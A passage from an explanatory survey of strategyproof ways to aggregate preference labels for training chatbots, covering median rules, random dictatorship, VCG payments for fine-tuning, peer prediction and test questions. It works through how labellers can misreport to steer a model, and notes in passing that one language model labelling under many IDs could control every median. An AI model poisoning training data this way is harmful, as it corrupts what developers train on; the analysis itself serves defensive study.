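Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a policy can set each feature independently, so that the average feature values of all possible policies fill a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. The best policy for a given set of weights then maximizes each feature with a positive weight and minimizes each feature with a negative weight.

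Take three labellers with these weights, and let each feature range from −1 to 1:

| | Directness | Risk coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −0.2 |
| Ben | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If everyone is honest, the mean and the median both lead to a policy that maximizes both features, which is worth 0.8 to Ana. Under averaging, she can report a weight of −2 on risk coverage, which makes the mean weight negative. The chatbot then stops covering risks, and she gets 1.2. Under the median rule, the same lie gains her nothing because her honest weight was already below the median.

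With an odd number of labellers, the median weight is positive exactly when a majority of the weights are positive. The rule therefore amounts to a majority vote, for each feature, on whether the chatbot should have more or less of it.

In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes account of the uncertainty in four steps (an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate):

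1. For each labeller $i$, fit a Bradley–Terry model to her labels alone. This gives an estimate $\hat\theta_i$ of her weights.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set $C_i$ that is large enough to contain the weights she labelled with, with high probability. The set is narrow for features that differed a lot within the pairs she compared, and wide for features that hardly differed.
3. Choose one set of weights from each $C_i$ and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible choice, and collect the results in a set $\mathscr{C}$.
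4. Rate each policy by the lowest value it gets from any weights in $\mathscr{C}$, and choose the policy with the highest rating:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\theta\in\mathscr{C}}\;\langle\theta,z_\pi\rangle$$

Here $z_\pi$ is the list of the policy's average features. The method is pessimistic because it scores each policy by the worst case the data allow.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that honesty would be exactly optimal if labellers could report their weights directly. Because the weights are estimated from labels instead, labellers have a small reason to exaggerate. Suppose each weight in the table is uncertain by 0.4 either way, and treat each weight's range separately. The median weight on directness could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7. Since its sign is uncertain, the safest policy sets directness to zero. If Cleo labels as though her weight were 0.5 instead of 0.3,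 the range becomes 0.1 to 0.9, so the chatbot becomes as direct as possible and she gains 0.3. If there were enough labels to reduce the uncertainty to 0.2, she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

The method requires knowing which labels came from the same person, which a typical preference dataset doesn't record. Suppose three labellers each compare A and B the same number of times, and A gets 55% of the pooled labels. All three might pick A 55% of the time, or two might pick it 45% of the time and the third 75%. The median labeller prefers A in the first case and B in the second, but the pooled data are identical. Pseudonymous IDs are enough if each belongs to a different person. Anyone who controls more than half of the accounts controls every median, and one language model labelling under many IDs could do the same.

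### How much a labeller can gain and how much welfare is lost

With probability at least $1-\delta$, a labeller's gain from misreporting under this method is at most

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labellers, $n$ the number of comparisons that each of them makes, and $c$ a constant. The bound halves when every labeller makes four times as many comparisons.

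The coverage coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures how well labeller $i$'s comparisons determine her view of every policy that training could produce. If there is only one feature and the two outputs in every pair differ by 1 on it, $\kappa_i$ is 1. If they differ by 1 in only one pair out of 100 and are the same in the rest, $\kappa_i$ is 10, and she has to make 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. $\kappa_i$ depends only on which pairs she saw, so she can't change it with her labels, but somebody who chooses the pairs can.

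With five features and 5,000 comparisons per labeller, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.03. With 4,000 features, closer to what a language model uses internally, it is about 0.9, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The constant can also be large because it contains a factor of $2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}$, where $L$ limits the size of the features and $B$ the size of the weights. This factor is about 5 when $LB$ is 1 and 150 when $LB$ is 5, because a labeller who nearly always makes the same choice reveals little about how strong her preference is.

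The bound on lost welfare, measured against the policy with the highest average utility, has two parts:

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \kappa_i^{*}$$

The first part comes from using a median instead of a mean, and the second from estimating the weights. The coefficient $\kappa_i^{*}$ is like $\kappa_i$ but covers only the best policy. The gain bound needs coverage of every policy because a misreport could lead to any of them. Under the box assumption, the method is not subject to the result that strategyproof training may reach only $1/k$ of the possible welfare. The proof of that result gives each reply its own feature, so a policy can have more of one feature only by having less of another.

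The first part of the bound isn't correct as it stands. The preprint's proof relies on a lemma that the median of many labellers' weights approaches their average. This is true if the weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60% of labellers give directness a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 10. The average is 3.4, so the best policy is as direct as possible. But the median is −1, so the method makes the policy as indirect as possible, however many labellers take part. This part of the bound therefore needs a further condition, such as symmetric opinion on every feature. The bound on the gain from misreporting doesn't use the lemma.

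The second part of the guarantee seems larger than necessary. It grows with $k$, so for a fixed number of comparisons per labeller, adding labellers eventually makes the guarantee worse. Ignoring constants and coverage, the two parts are equal when each labeller makes $k^3$ comparisons, or a million each for 100 labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues get the factor of $k$ by replacing the labellers' estimates one at a time and adding up the effects. A median can't move further than the largest error in any one estimate, so a sharper proof could probably avoid this factor.

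They extend both bounds to tasks that take several steps, but the preprint includes no experiments.

### Describing a model by its effect on people

Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, leave estimation aside and take each person's weights as given. They imagine a model that has to choose between two options in each query. The options in query $z$ differ in their features by $\alpha_z$, and the model has weights $\theta$, so it picks the first option with probability $\sigma(\langle\alpha_z,\theta\rangle)$. They define the model's impact as

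$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\langle\alpha_z,\theta\rangle)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

The model's impact $\psi$ lists how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip would, averaged over the queries it meets in use. A person with weights $\theta_i$ gets a welfare of $\langle\theta_i,\psi\rangle$, also relative to a coin flip. Suppose that, in the job question, A scores 1 higher than B on directness and 1 lower on risk coverage. If the model picks A 73% of the time, its impact is $(0.23,-0.23)$. Someone who cares only about directness gains 0.23, and someone who cares only about risk coverage loses 0.23.

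In this setting, a model's impact is enough to work out everybody's welfare, even if the model has billions of parameters. Welfare is a weighted sum of the impact's components, whereas it depends on the parameters in a complicated way. Each query contributes a line segment of possible impacts, and the segments add up to a convex shape. If each query involves only one feature, this shape is Kleine Buening and colleagues' box. The developer's task is then to choose a point in the shape, and every point inside it corresponds to exactly one set of model weights, ignoring weights that affect no query.

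A rule is then strategyproof if and only if each participant gets her favourite impact from a menu that depends only on the other participants' reports. Rules had the same form in the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, where Ana's ballot fixed Ben's menu. This condition doesn't tell a developer how to construct the menus. Finding an explicit description of all strategyproof rules is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a finite list of options.

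### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore look at families of rules that are easier to describe. In one family, the developer uses each person's weights to work out which option that person prefers in each query, then holds a separate vote on each query. The voting rule can differ between queries and need not be majority rule. It only has to meet two conditions: an extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it, and the model always chooses an option that everyone prefers.

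All rules in this family are strategyproof. Exaggeration has no effect, because a vote records only which option a participant chose, not how strongly she prefers it. If she votes for the option she likes less, this can hurt her on that query but never help her, and it has no effect on the others. Her welfare is a sum over queries, so honest votes are best overall. A developer could, for example, let a simple majority decide questions of tone but require 90% support before the chatbot gives a risky reply, without giving anyone a reason to lie.

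If the model instead chooses each option with probability equal to its share of the vote, the result is a random dictatorship, in which the model follows a person drawn at random. On a query that splits people 60–40, the model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time. Drawing one person and following her on every query gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing a new person for each query. The developer can also give some people a greater chance of being drawn, as long as it sets those chances before seeing any reports.

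A single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship, or come as close to it as we like, without a separate model for each person who might be drawn. It only has to match the random dictatorship's impact, so it may answer individual queries differently. Suppose there is only one feature, which 60% of people like and 40% dislike, and two equally common queries. The options differ by 1 on this feature in the first query and by 2 in the second. A random dictatorship picks the option with more of the feature 60% of the time in both queries. A single model that picks it 56% of the time in the first and 62% in the second gives everyone the same total welfare as the random dictatorship.

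The guarantee covers only the step from weights to votes. The developer still has to estimate the weights from labels, and a labeller who is nearly indifferent on some query could exaggerate, as Cleo did, to make sure the estimate has the right sign.

### Welfare lost in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues used existing records of people's choices to calculate how much lower welfare would be under a random dictatorship than under the model with the highest average welfare.

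| Domain | Data | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Choices between two patients, about 400 per person | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses | 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 19 people involved in a food charity, 45 choices each | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | Moral Machine, people with 100–500 responses | 41.8% | 0.41 |

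The margin is the majority's share minus the minority's, so 0.66 corresponds to an 83–17 split. A random dictatorship loses less when people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly differed in how much weight they gave to a feature, while in the other two datasets they often disagreed about whether it was good or bad.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe these losses as limited compared with the worst case, in which a random dictatorship can achieve almost none of the possible welfare. (The guarantee of at least $1/k$ doesn't apply here, because welfare relative to a coin flip can be negative.) But 26% is a large loss for chatbot responses. Much of it may come from the randomness. If everyone cared equally, a random dictatorship would lose 34% on a query with an 83–17 split, because it gives the minority's answer 17% of the time. A majority vote on each query is also strategyproof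 and would lose nothing in that case, but it was not included in the comparison.

The trolley figure is the least reliable. On choices held out from the fit, the individual models had an average log loss of 1.005, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50–50. Estimates that noisy could make people look more divided than they are and overstate the loss from using the rule. The calculations also treat all the recorded choices as honest, so they estimate that loss but not how much misreporting the rule would prevent.

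### When pooled training is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that anonymous pooling can be strategyproof because the fitted model has the same impact as a procedure that answers each query by drawing a random labeller and copying her label, as long as the mix of queries is the same in training and in use. If labellers always mark the option they prefer, that procedure is one of the strategyproof voting rules. Yet Kleine Buening and colleagues say that existing methods are not strategyproof, and the Borda theorem suggests how to manipulate a pooled fit. These results are compatible if we distinguish what labellers can report from what counts as the outcome.

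| | The model chooses between two options with the fitted probabilities | Training favours the highest-scoring reply |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers always mark the option they prefer | Nobody gains by misreporting | Ana can make A win by marking D above B |
| Honest labels vary with the strength of preference | Everyone gains by exaggerating | Exaggeration and false feature weights can both pay |

The rows differ in what a labeller can exaggerate. A labeller whose honest labels vary can exaggerate by marking her favourite more often, but one who already marks it every time cannot. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove both results. In their model too, when labels are noisy, a labeller always gains by claiming stronger preferences, however strong her claims already are. If a labeller supplies a tenth of the labels, marking A every time instead of 73% of the time raises the model's use of A by 2.7 percentage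 points.

The columns differ in what happens to a losing option. In the earlier four-reply example, Ana's false label for D over B leaves her worse off when the model reproduces the split in the labels, but better off when training strongly favours the top-scoring reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples belong in the second column and concern methods other than anonymous pooling.

It follows from the first column that each labeller with noisy preferences does best by always marking the option she prefers, whatever the others do. If they all do this, the pool becomes a random dictatorship, under which nobody can gain any further. Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition would count this as misreporting by everyone, even if the developer had asked which reply each labeller prefers, so part of the disagreement is about what an honest label is.

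Replacing noisy honest labels with labels that always mark the favourite still affects the result. Suppose 60 labellers prefer B by 0.2 and 40 prefer A by 3. With noisy honest labels, A gets 65% of the labels, because the 40 choose it almost every time and the 60 choose it a little under half the time. If everyone always marks their favourite, A gets 40%, because the labels no longer reflect how strongly each person prefers one option.

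Chatbots don't fit the first column well, because they compose a reply from countless possibilities instead of choosing between two.

### What the rules give up

Rules that ignore exaggeration also ignore real differences in how much people care. Suppose the chatbot must choose between a direct reply (directness 1) and an indirect one (directness −1) for the population where 60% give directness a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 10. The table shows the average welfare in each group, compared with choosing between the replies by coin flip.

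| Rule | Use of the direct reply | The 60% | The 40% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 100% | −1 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Median, or majority vote | 0% | 1 | −10 | −3.4 |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 0.2 | −2 | −0.7 |

The first rule is clearly the best here, but it relies on honest reports. If the 60% all claimed a weight of −7, the indirect reply would win. The better choice depends on whether the developer expects more harm from false claims of intensity or from ignoring true ones. I expect the median to do well on questions that people care about equally, such as tone, and badly where a minority has far more at stake.

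A strategyproof rule protects only against misreporting by individuals, so people can still trade votes to make the result reflect some of the strength of their preferences. Suppose Ana's weights on two features are (1, −0.2), Ben's are (−0.2, 1) and Cleo's are (−0.3, −0.3). If everyone reports honestly, the median is negative for both features, which gives Ana and Ben −0.8 each and Cleo 0.6. If Ana and Ben both report that they like both features, they get 0.8 each and Cleo gets −0.6. Total welfare rises in this example, but a group with weak preferences could make the same kind of deal.

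Minorities do worst under majority voting if the same people lose every vote. A random dictatorship gives them a share of the answers, and in all four datasets it produced the smallest differences in welfare between people when choices were nearly deterministic. But it also gives dangerous minorities a share, so if one person in 100 wants the chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the chatbot will do so one time in 100 unless the developer excludes that option or puts the query to a vote with a high threshold.

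Another way to protect minorities is to set a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall, and maximise average welfare subject to that. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the chatbot data, the floor removed the worst outcomes, and a small number of people accounted for most of the resulting loss in welfare to everyone else. But the floor isn't strategyproof in general. One version maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off, and Ana could exploit such a rule by pretending to dislike risk warnings. A strict floor can also prevent any decision. In the directness dispute, the chatbot would have to flip a coin if nobody were allowed to do worse than under a coin flip.

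All these rules assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by adding squared features. Only in the kidney data did the more flexible model predict people's choices better on every measure, and treating its preferences as linear would have reduced welfare by between 0.9% and 4.0% across the four datasets. These results suggest that ignoring curvature does little harm, but the test can't detect missing features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that there may be no linear or even polynomial function of the features that represents the ranking a developer wants. If humour isn't among the features, a labeller who cares about it can't report it honestly. She may express it through other features instead, and none of the rules' guarantees covers that case.

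## Paying labellers for truthful labels

A rule that uses money can take account of how much people care, unlike the median or a majority vote. If claiming a stronger preference costs more, people have a reason not to overstate theirs, and the developer can use what they report.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out using payments to elicit truthful labels, because it assumes that participants may rank the outcomes in any order. Once a payment is part of the outcome, some rankings are no longer plausible, since nobody prefers to pay more for the same chatbot. Most payment schemes also assume that each participant values a policy at some sum of money, and that her overall benefit is that sum minus what she pays. A designer can then charge participants for influence over the policy. But a dollar counts the same whoever pays it, so a rich participant who cares a little about the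 policy can outweigh a poor one who cares a lot.

### Charging for influence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as the hospitals of a city. The groups don't submit labels. Each reports a finished reward model and the number of its members, and the developer trains the policy $\theta$ to maximise

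$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(\theta)-D(\theta,\theta_{\text{init}})$$

where $w_i$ is the size of group $i$, $v_i(\theta)$ is the average reward that each of its members gets from the policy, and $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

Without payments, honesty is rarely a group's best choice. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group likes some replies more than others but puts a positive value on all of them, it gains by understating the value of its least favourite, whatever the other groups report. A group that already values its least favourite at zero can't do this, but the researchers argue that it will nearly always gain from some other misreport.

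Their remedy extends a classic auction design, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the harm she does to the others. Let $W_{-i}(\theta)$ be the developer's objective with group $i$'s own value left out. The group pays

$$p_i=\max_{\theta}W_{-i}(\theta)-W_{-i}(\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the policy that the developer trains on everybody's reports. The first term is how well the others could have done without the group, and the second is how well they do with it.

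Suppose Ana speaks for two people who each value reply A at $1,000 and reply B at nothing, while Ben speaks only for himself and has the opposite values. The chatbot starts at 50–50, and the penalty is $1,000 times the KL divergence. With honest reports, the chatbot gives A 73% of the time. Without Ana's group, it would have given B 73% of the time, which is worth $731 to Ben, or $620 after the penalty. With her group, Ben gets $269, or $158 after the penalty. Ana's group therefore pays the $462 difference.

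| Size Ana reports | Use of A | Worth to her group | Charge | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1,000 | $120 | $880 |
| 2 (true) | 73% | $1,462 | $462 | $1,000 |
| 3 | 88% | $1,762 | $829 | $933 |
| 4 | 95% | $1,905 | $1,075 | $830 |

Exaggeration still changes the chatbot, but any further exaggeration raises the group's charge by more than the group gains. This is because the charge makes the group's net benefit equal to the developer's whole objective, minus an amount that the group can't affect. The group therefore wants the developer to maximise the true objective, which requires true reports. Ben also pays, but only $83, because he changes the chatbot less.

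Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is optimal for every group whatever the others report, that no charge is negative, and that no honest group has a negative net benefit. They show that, for common penalties such as the KL divergence, any other payments that make honesty optimal differ from these charges only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. A developer could therefore pay labellers a fixed wage and deduct the charge.

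The guarantee covers one participant at a time, and the same example shows how two could get around it together. If Ana's two members register as separate groups, they pay $111 each, or $222 in total, for the same chatbot as before. If each then claims to speak for ten people, the chatbot gives A almost every time, and each pays only about 12 cents, because each claim makes the other appear to do little harm.

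Errors in the reported reward models also weaken the guarantee. If the developer's version of a reward model is off by at most $\epsilon$ for every possible reply, a group can gain up to $2w_i\epsilon$ by misreporting. For Ana's group, an error of 5% of the scale allows a gain of up to $200. The bound keeps the gain small only if the largest error over all replies is small, which is hard to achieve with reward models that get a quarter of held-out labels wrong.

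Calculating the charges also takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can pick the comparison model from versions saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but gives up the strict guarantee, since those versions depend on the group's own report. Alternatively, it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can produce negative charges. Economists have trained neural networks to set payments in auctions by penalising the network whenever a search finds a profitable misreport. An and Du warn that a weak search can miss such misreports, so an auction may look safe during training and still be open to manipulation.

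Sun and colleagues ran experiments with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and two simulated groups. In one task, the first group wanted harmless replies and the second wanted funny ones. In the other, they cared about the faithfulness and the overall quality of summaries. The first group could inflate its size or subtract some of the other group's reward model from its own, much as Ana earlier invented a dislike of risk warnings. Both lies got it a model it liked better, but with the charges in place, honesty was best in every case tested. The experiments are useful because they show that such lies work with real reward models. The result about honesty follows from the theorem, because Sun and colleagues chose the best policy from a short list of ready-made models and so always found the exact optimum.

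Payments can't make labellers truthful under every training rule. Sun and colleagues note that their payment formula doesn't fit MaxMin-RLHF, which favours whoever is worst off, and a small example shows that no other formula would work either. Suppose a balanced reply is worth $500 to Ana and a blunt one $750, while Ben values them at $500 and $375. The rule picks the balanced reply. If Ana cared only a third as much, the replies would be worth $167 and $250 to her, and the rule would pick the blunt one to help her. To keep her from understating her values when she cares a lot, a formula must charge her at least $250 more for the blunt reply than for the balanced one. But if the difference is more than $83, she gains by overstating her values when she cares little, so no formula can keep her truthful in both cases.

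### Advertisers, opinions and weights

VCG payments work only if the developer finds the best policy given the reports. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, argue that this is infeasible for language models, and that a participant may gain by lying if the policy is good but not the best. In their auction, MOSAIC, advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply to a single question. A model first writes a list of candidate replies, and each advertiser reports how much it values each one. The auction then picks a reply at random, favouring candidates that the advertisers value and that the original chatbot would have been likely to give.

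No training takes place, and the list is short enough for the auction to calculate the best odds exactly. Honesty is therefore optimal even if the list is poor. With A and B as the only candidates and the values from the earlier example, Ana's group would again pay $462. Advertisers could still try to manipulate the auction through the short descriptions they supply of themselves, which help to determine what goes on the list, so Soumalias and colleagues want these to be factual and easy to verify. They tested the auction on 50 invented questions with two made-up advertisers each, and found that 20 candidates brought it close to the best possible odds. The user doesn't bid, so her interests count only through the original chatbot's preferences.

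Park and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, stay closer to ordinary labelling. Their labellers report a probability for each answer instead of picking one. In their example, one labeller gives A 60% and the others give it 20%. The aggregation rule takes the lowest probability that any labeller gave each answer, then rescales, so A ends up with one third. If the first labeller claims 87% instead, A ends up with the 60% she wanted.

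To prevent this, Park and colleagues charge each labeller for how far she moves the pooled opinion away from everyone else's. They acknowledge that most RLHF projects have no such charge, and suggest that a government could collect it as a tax or a company could deduct it from pay. Honesty is the best strategy for a labeller who wants the pooled opinion to match her own. But further training can turn a 60–40 opinion into a much more lopsided one, so a labeller who cares about the finished chatbot may want a pooled opinion that differs from hers.

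Hao and Duan, in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid money because billing is complicated. They pay in influence. In each round, labellers report the probability that one reply is better. The developer later learns from customers which reply they preferred, and multiplies each labeller's weight by

$$1-\alpha\times(\text{average squared error})$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. A labeller who thinks A has a 73% chance expects a squared error of 0.20 if she says so, 0.25 if she says 95%, and 0.73 if she says zero. Honesty keeps her weight as high as possible. Over many rounds, the weighted average also becomes nearly as accurate as the best single labeller, which neither a plain average nor a median achieves.

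How much weight a labeller loses by lying depends on how often she lies. With five labellers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan would set $\alpha$ at about 0.12. If she always reports zero when she believes 73%, her final weight is about a thousandth of what honesty would have given her. If she does this on only one prompt in 50, her final weight is 12% lower than if she had been honest. A lie in the last round doesn't reduce her influence, because she has no later round in which to use her weight. Their theorem assumes that a labeller wants only weight, but a labeller with a cause wants weight in order to use it.

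| | Who reports | What they report | What lying costs | What honesty means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Groups of users | A reward model and a group size | A charge for the effect on other groups | Reporting true values and numbers |
| Soumalias and colleagues | Advertisers | A value for each candidate reply | A charge for each answer | Reporting true values |
| Park and colleagues | Labellers | A probability for each answer | A tax or a deduction from pay | Reporting one's own opinion |
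| Hao and Duan | Labellers | The chance that one reply is better | Weight in later rounds | Reporting a forecast of what customers prefer |

### When nobody knows the right answer

In Hao and Duan's model, the developer eventually learns what customers preferred. Often a developer never learns this and can only check a label against other people's labels. Payment schemes that use such checks are called peer prediction. Simple bonuses for agreement can reward labellers for hiding what they saw and for all giving the same obvious answer. When they all give the same answer, the equilibrium is called uninformative because the labels no longer depend on the outputs. A good scheme has to reward a labeller for being honest when others are honest, and has to pay more for honesty than labellers would earn in any uninformative equilibrium.

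Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each labeller for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score for answer } k=\log\frac{\text{actual share giving } k}{\text{average predicted share for } k}$$

The average is a geometric mean. A second, smaller payment rewards accurate predictions. The scheme relies on people's tendency to expect their own opinion to be more common than people who don't share it expect.

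In the earlier example of labellers who check calculations, one who finds a mistake expects 36% of the others to report it, while one who finds nothing expects 19% to report a mistake. If there is a mistake, 40% of a large group will report it, which is above the average prediction of 24%. Under the truth serum, a labeller who found the mistake can expect to score 0.30 for reporting it and −0.17 for hiding it. If everybody always writes "no mistake" and predicts that everybody else will, they all score zero.

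The drawback is the extra question. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, point out that the truth serum and its successors require complicated reports, while simpler schemes assume that all tasks are alike in advance. Comparisons don't fit that assumption, because the answers for A against B and B against C say something about A against C. Their own scheme makes use of this. A labeller $i$ compares A with B. A second labeller, $j$, compares a third reply, C, with B, and a third labeller, $k$, compares C with A. Write 1 if a labeller prefers the first reply in her pair and −1 if she prefers the second. Labeller $i$ receives

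$$s_i s_j-s_i s_k$$

If she picks A, she gains when $j$ thinks C beats B and loses when $k$ thinks C beats A. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A.

Suppose the three replies have scores of 1, 0 and −1, nobody knows in advance which reply has which score, and labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. A labeller who prefers A should expect 58% of others to prefer C to B, and 42% to prefer C to A. Reporting A then earns her 0.33 on average, and reporting B loses her 0.33. If the others always pick the first reply or choose at random, her expected payment is zero whatever she reports.

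The assumption about preferences is called strong stochastic transitivity. If most people would pick A over B, and most would pick B over C, then the majority for A over C must be larger than either of those. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies it. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in which everybody behaves alike pays more. One pays the same, in which everybody reverses every label, but a developer would notice if all the worst replies won. They also prove that no essentially different formula for three such reports works in every case where this one does. Payments are −2, 0 or 2, so the developer has to add 2 to each if nobody is to owe money. (The paper suggests adding 1, which isn't enough.)

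Chen and colleagues tried the formula on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% would have earned a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about half if they had answered at random. Nobody was paid, and the main test used only women of similar age from similar regions, selected to suit the model.

The selection matters because the scheme assumes that labellers are interchangeable, and its designers accept that it may fail when opinion is polarised. In the job question, let C be a reply that is blunter than B and more cautious than A. Suppose 73% of labellers always prefer the blunter reply and 27% always prefer the more cautious one. On average, a labeller from the minority loses 0.92 if she honestly marks B and gains 0.92 if she marks A. The scheme therefore pays the minority to pretend that they agree with the majority on contested questions,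 where people have most reason to misreport.

### Test questions

Developers can also include questions whose answers they already know. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* describes uses for these "gold" questions, including screening labellers, weighting their labels and triggering bonuses. OpenAI screened labellers for InstructGPT with a test of this kind. Coyne notes that it also had applicants write replies to sensitive prompts and graded those.

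AI assistance makes such bonuses expensive because labellers can accept a good AI suggestion without checking it and still usually earn the bonus. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) credits this finding to Bastani and Cachon. Suppose checking an answer properly takes 50 cents' worth of effort. If the suggestion is right 90% of the time, checking raises a labeller's chance of a bonus by at most ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $5 per question. If the suggestion is right 99% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $50.

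Most preference labels can't be checked against a correct answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that the quality of the finished model can't be used instead, because it depends on too many people and is known too long after the labelling to show how hard any one of them worked. A developer can therefore test labellers only on pairs where almost everyone would agree.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reaches the same criterion by modelling a labeller who gets a bonus for passing a test, and adds a second criterion, that the test questions should look like the ordinary ones. In standard statistics, the chance of misjudging a labeller falls exponentially as the number of test questions $n$ grows. When the labeller responds strategically to the test, the corresponding rate is only $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, so going from 100 questions to 400 reduces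 the problem by a little more than half. This is probably because a strategic labeller works just hard enough to be near the pass mark, where a test is worst at telling good work from bad.

This scheme has also come closest to a real trial. The researchers ran experiments with annotators whose pay depended on the test, and found that the golden questions revealed more about how people behaved than the usual attention checks, which tell people to choose a particular answer. Tests of the other schemes mostly used simulated participants or old data.

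Golden questions don't suit ordinary users, who write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to test users through the replies instead. When a chatbot shows a user two answers to choose from, one comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not. They model the chance that user $j$ does so as

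$$\frac12+\eta_j\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-flipping to 1 for full attention. If $\mu$ is 70%, a user who picks the stronger model 65% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.75. The developer estimates $\eta_j$ from each user's history, and trains only on labels from attentive users.

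A user's choices alone can't determine both $\eta_j$ and $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu$ at 60%, or barely attentive ($\eta_j=0.2$) with $\mu$ at 100%. Cai and Li therefore need a separate estimate of $\mu$, and suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples. That seems too few, because with 30 examples the estimate would typically be off by about eight points. The user who picks the stronger model 65% of the time could then have an attentiveness anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.

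The filter can also treat a user's taste as carelessness. A user who likes short answers may often choose the weaker model's answers because they are shorter, and the filter would then drop her labels even though she read everything. Dropping people for poor quality can shift the verdicts, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with inconsistent raters. Cai and Li report that their filter improved the models they trained. A user who knew about the filter and wanted her labels to count would have a reason to choose whichever answer looked like the stronger model's, even though the filter isn't a payment.

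### Labellers who care more about the chatbot than the money

Test questions and peer prediction target labellers who would rather not make the effort. Chen and colleagues state that their labellers care only about payment and do not want to distort the ranking. A labeller who does want to influence the ranking can pass every test question, because these are easy, and lie only on questions where the answer is disputed. For example, Cai and Li's filter would keep a user who wants fewer refusals and misreports only on comparisons involving refusals, as long as she picks the stronger model in the other comparisons.

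A large enough payment would deter her, but it may have to be very large. Suppose a contractor supplies 1,000 labels, and changing the chatbot's behaviour is worth $5,000 to her, or $5 for each false label. In the *Carrot and Stick* example, a lie costs her 0.65 on average, so the developer would have to multiply the payments by nearly eight. She could then gain or lose $15 on a single comparison, whereas a human label normally costs $2–5. A labeller working for a competitor might have far more than $5,000 at stake. With 10,000 participants, each has so little influence that a few cents might be enough, but their motive to misreport would already be weak.

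VCG charges don't have this weakness in theory, because they take account of how much participants care about the policy. In practice, the developer has to be able to collect them. If it can take back only a $500 wage from Ana's group, the group can report a size of four, get $1,905 worth of influence and pay $500, which leaves it $405 better off than if it had reported honestly. An AI labeller has no use for a wage. A developer could train the model with the payments as a reward, but this would replace whatever had biased its labels only if the training worked.

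## Evidence that people and language models report strategically

Payments can fail to prevent misreporting when labellers care more about the chatbot than about the money. Such people seem common, at least when the sums are small. In a series of bargaining experiments, participants gave up part of their earnings when they knew their choices would train an AI.

### People who knew they were training an AI

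The experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the second player accepts, both take their shares. If she rejects, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 217 people recruited online each accepted or rejected 24 offers for splitting $10. Half the offers supposedly came from another person and half from an AI. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a reminder and a picture of a webcam in every round. The control group heard nothing about training. Both groups accepted offers of $4 to $6 about equally often, but the training group rejected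 more offers of $1 to $3, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations going by the reported test statistics.

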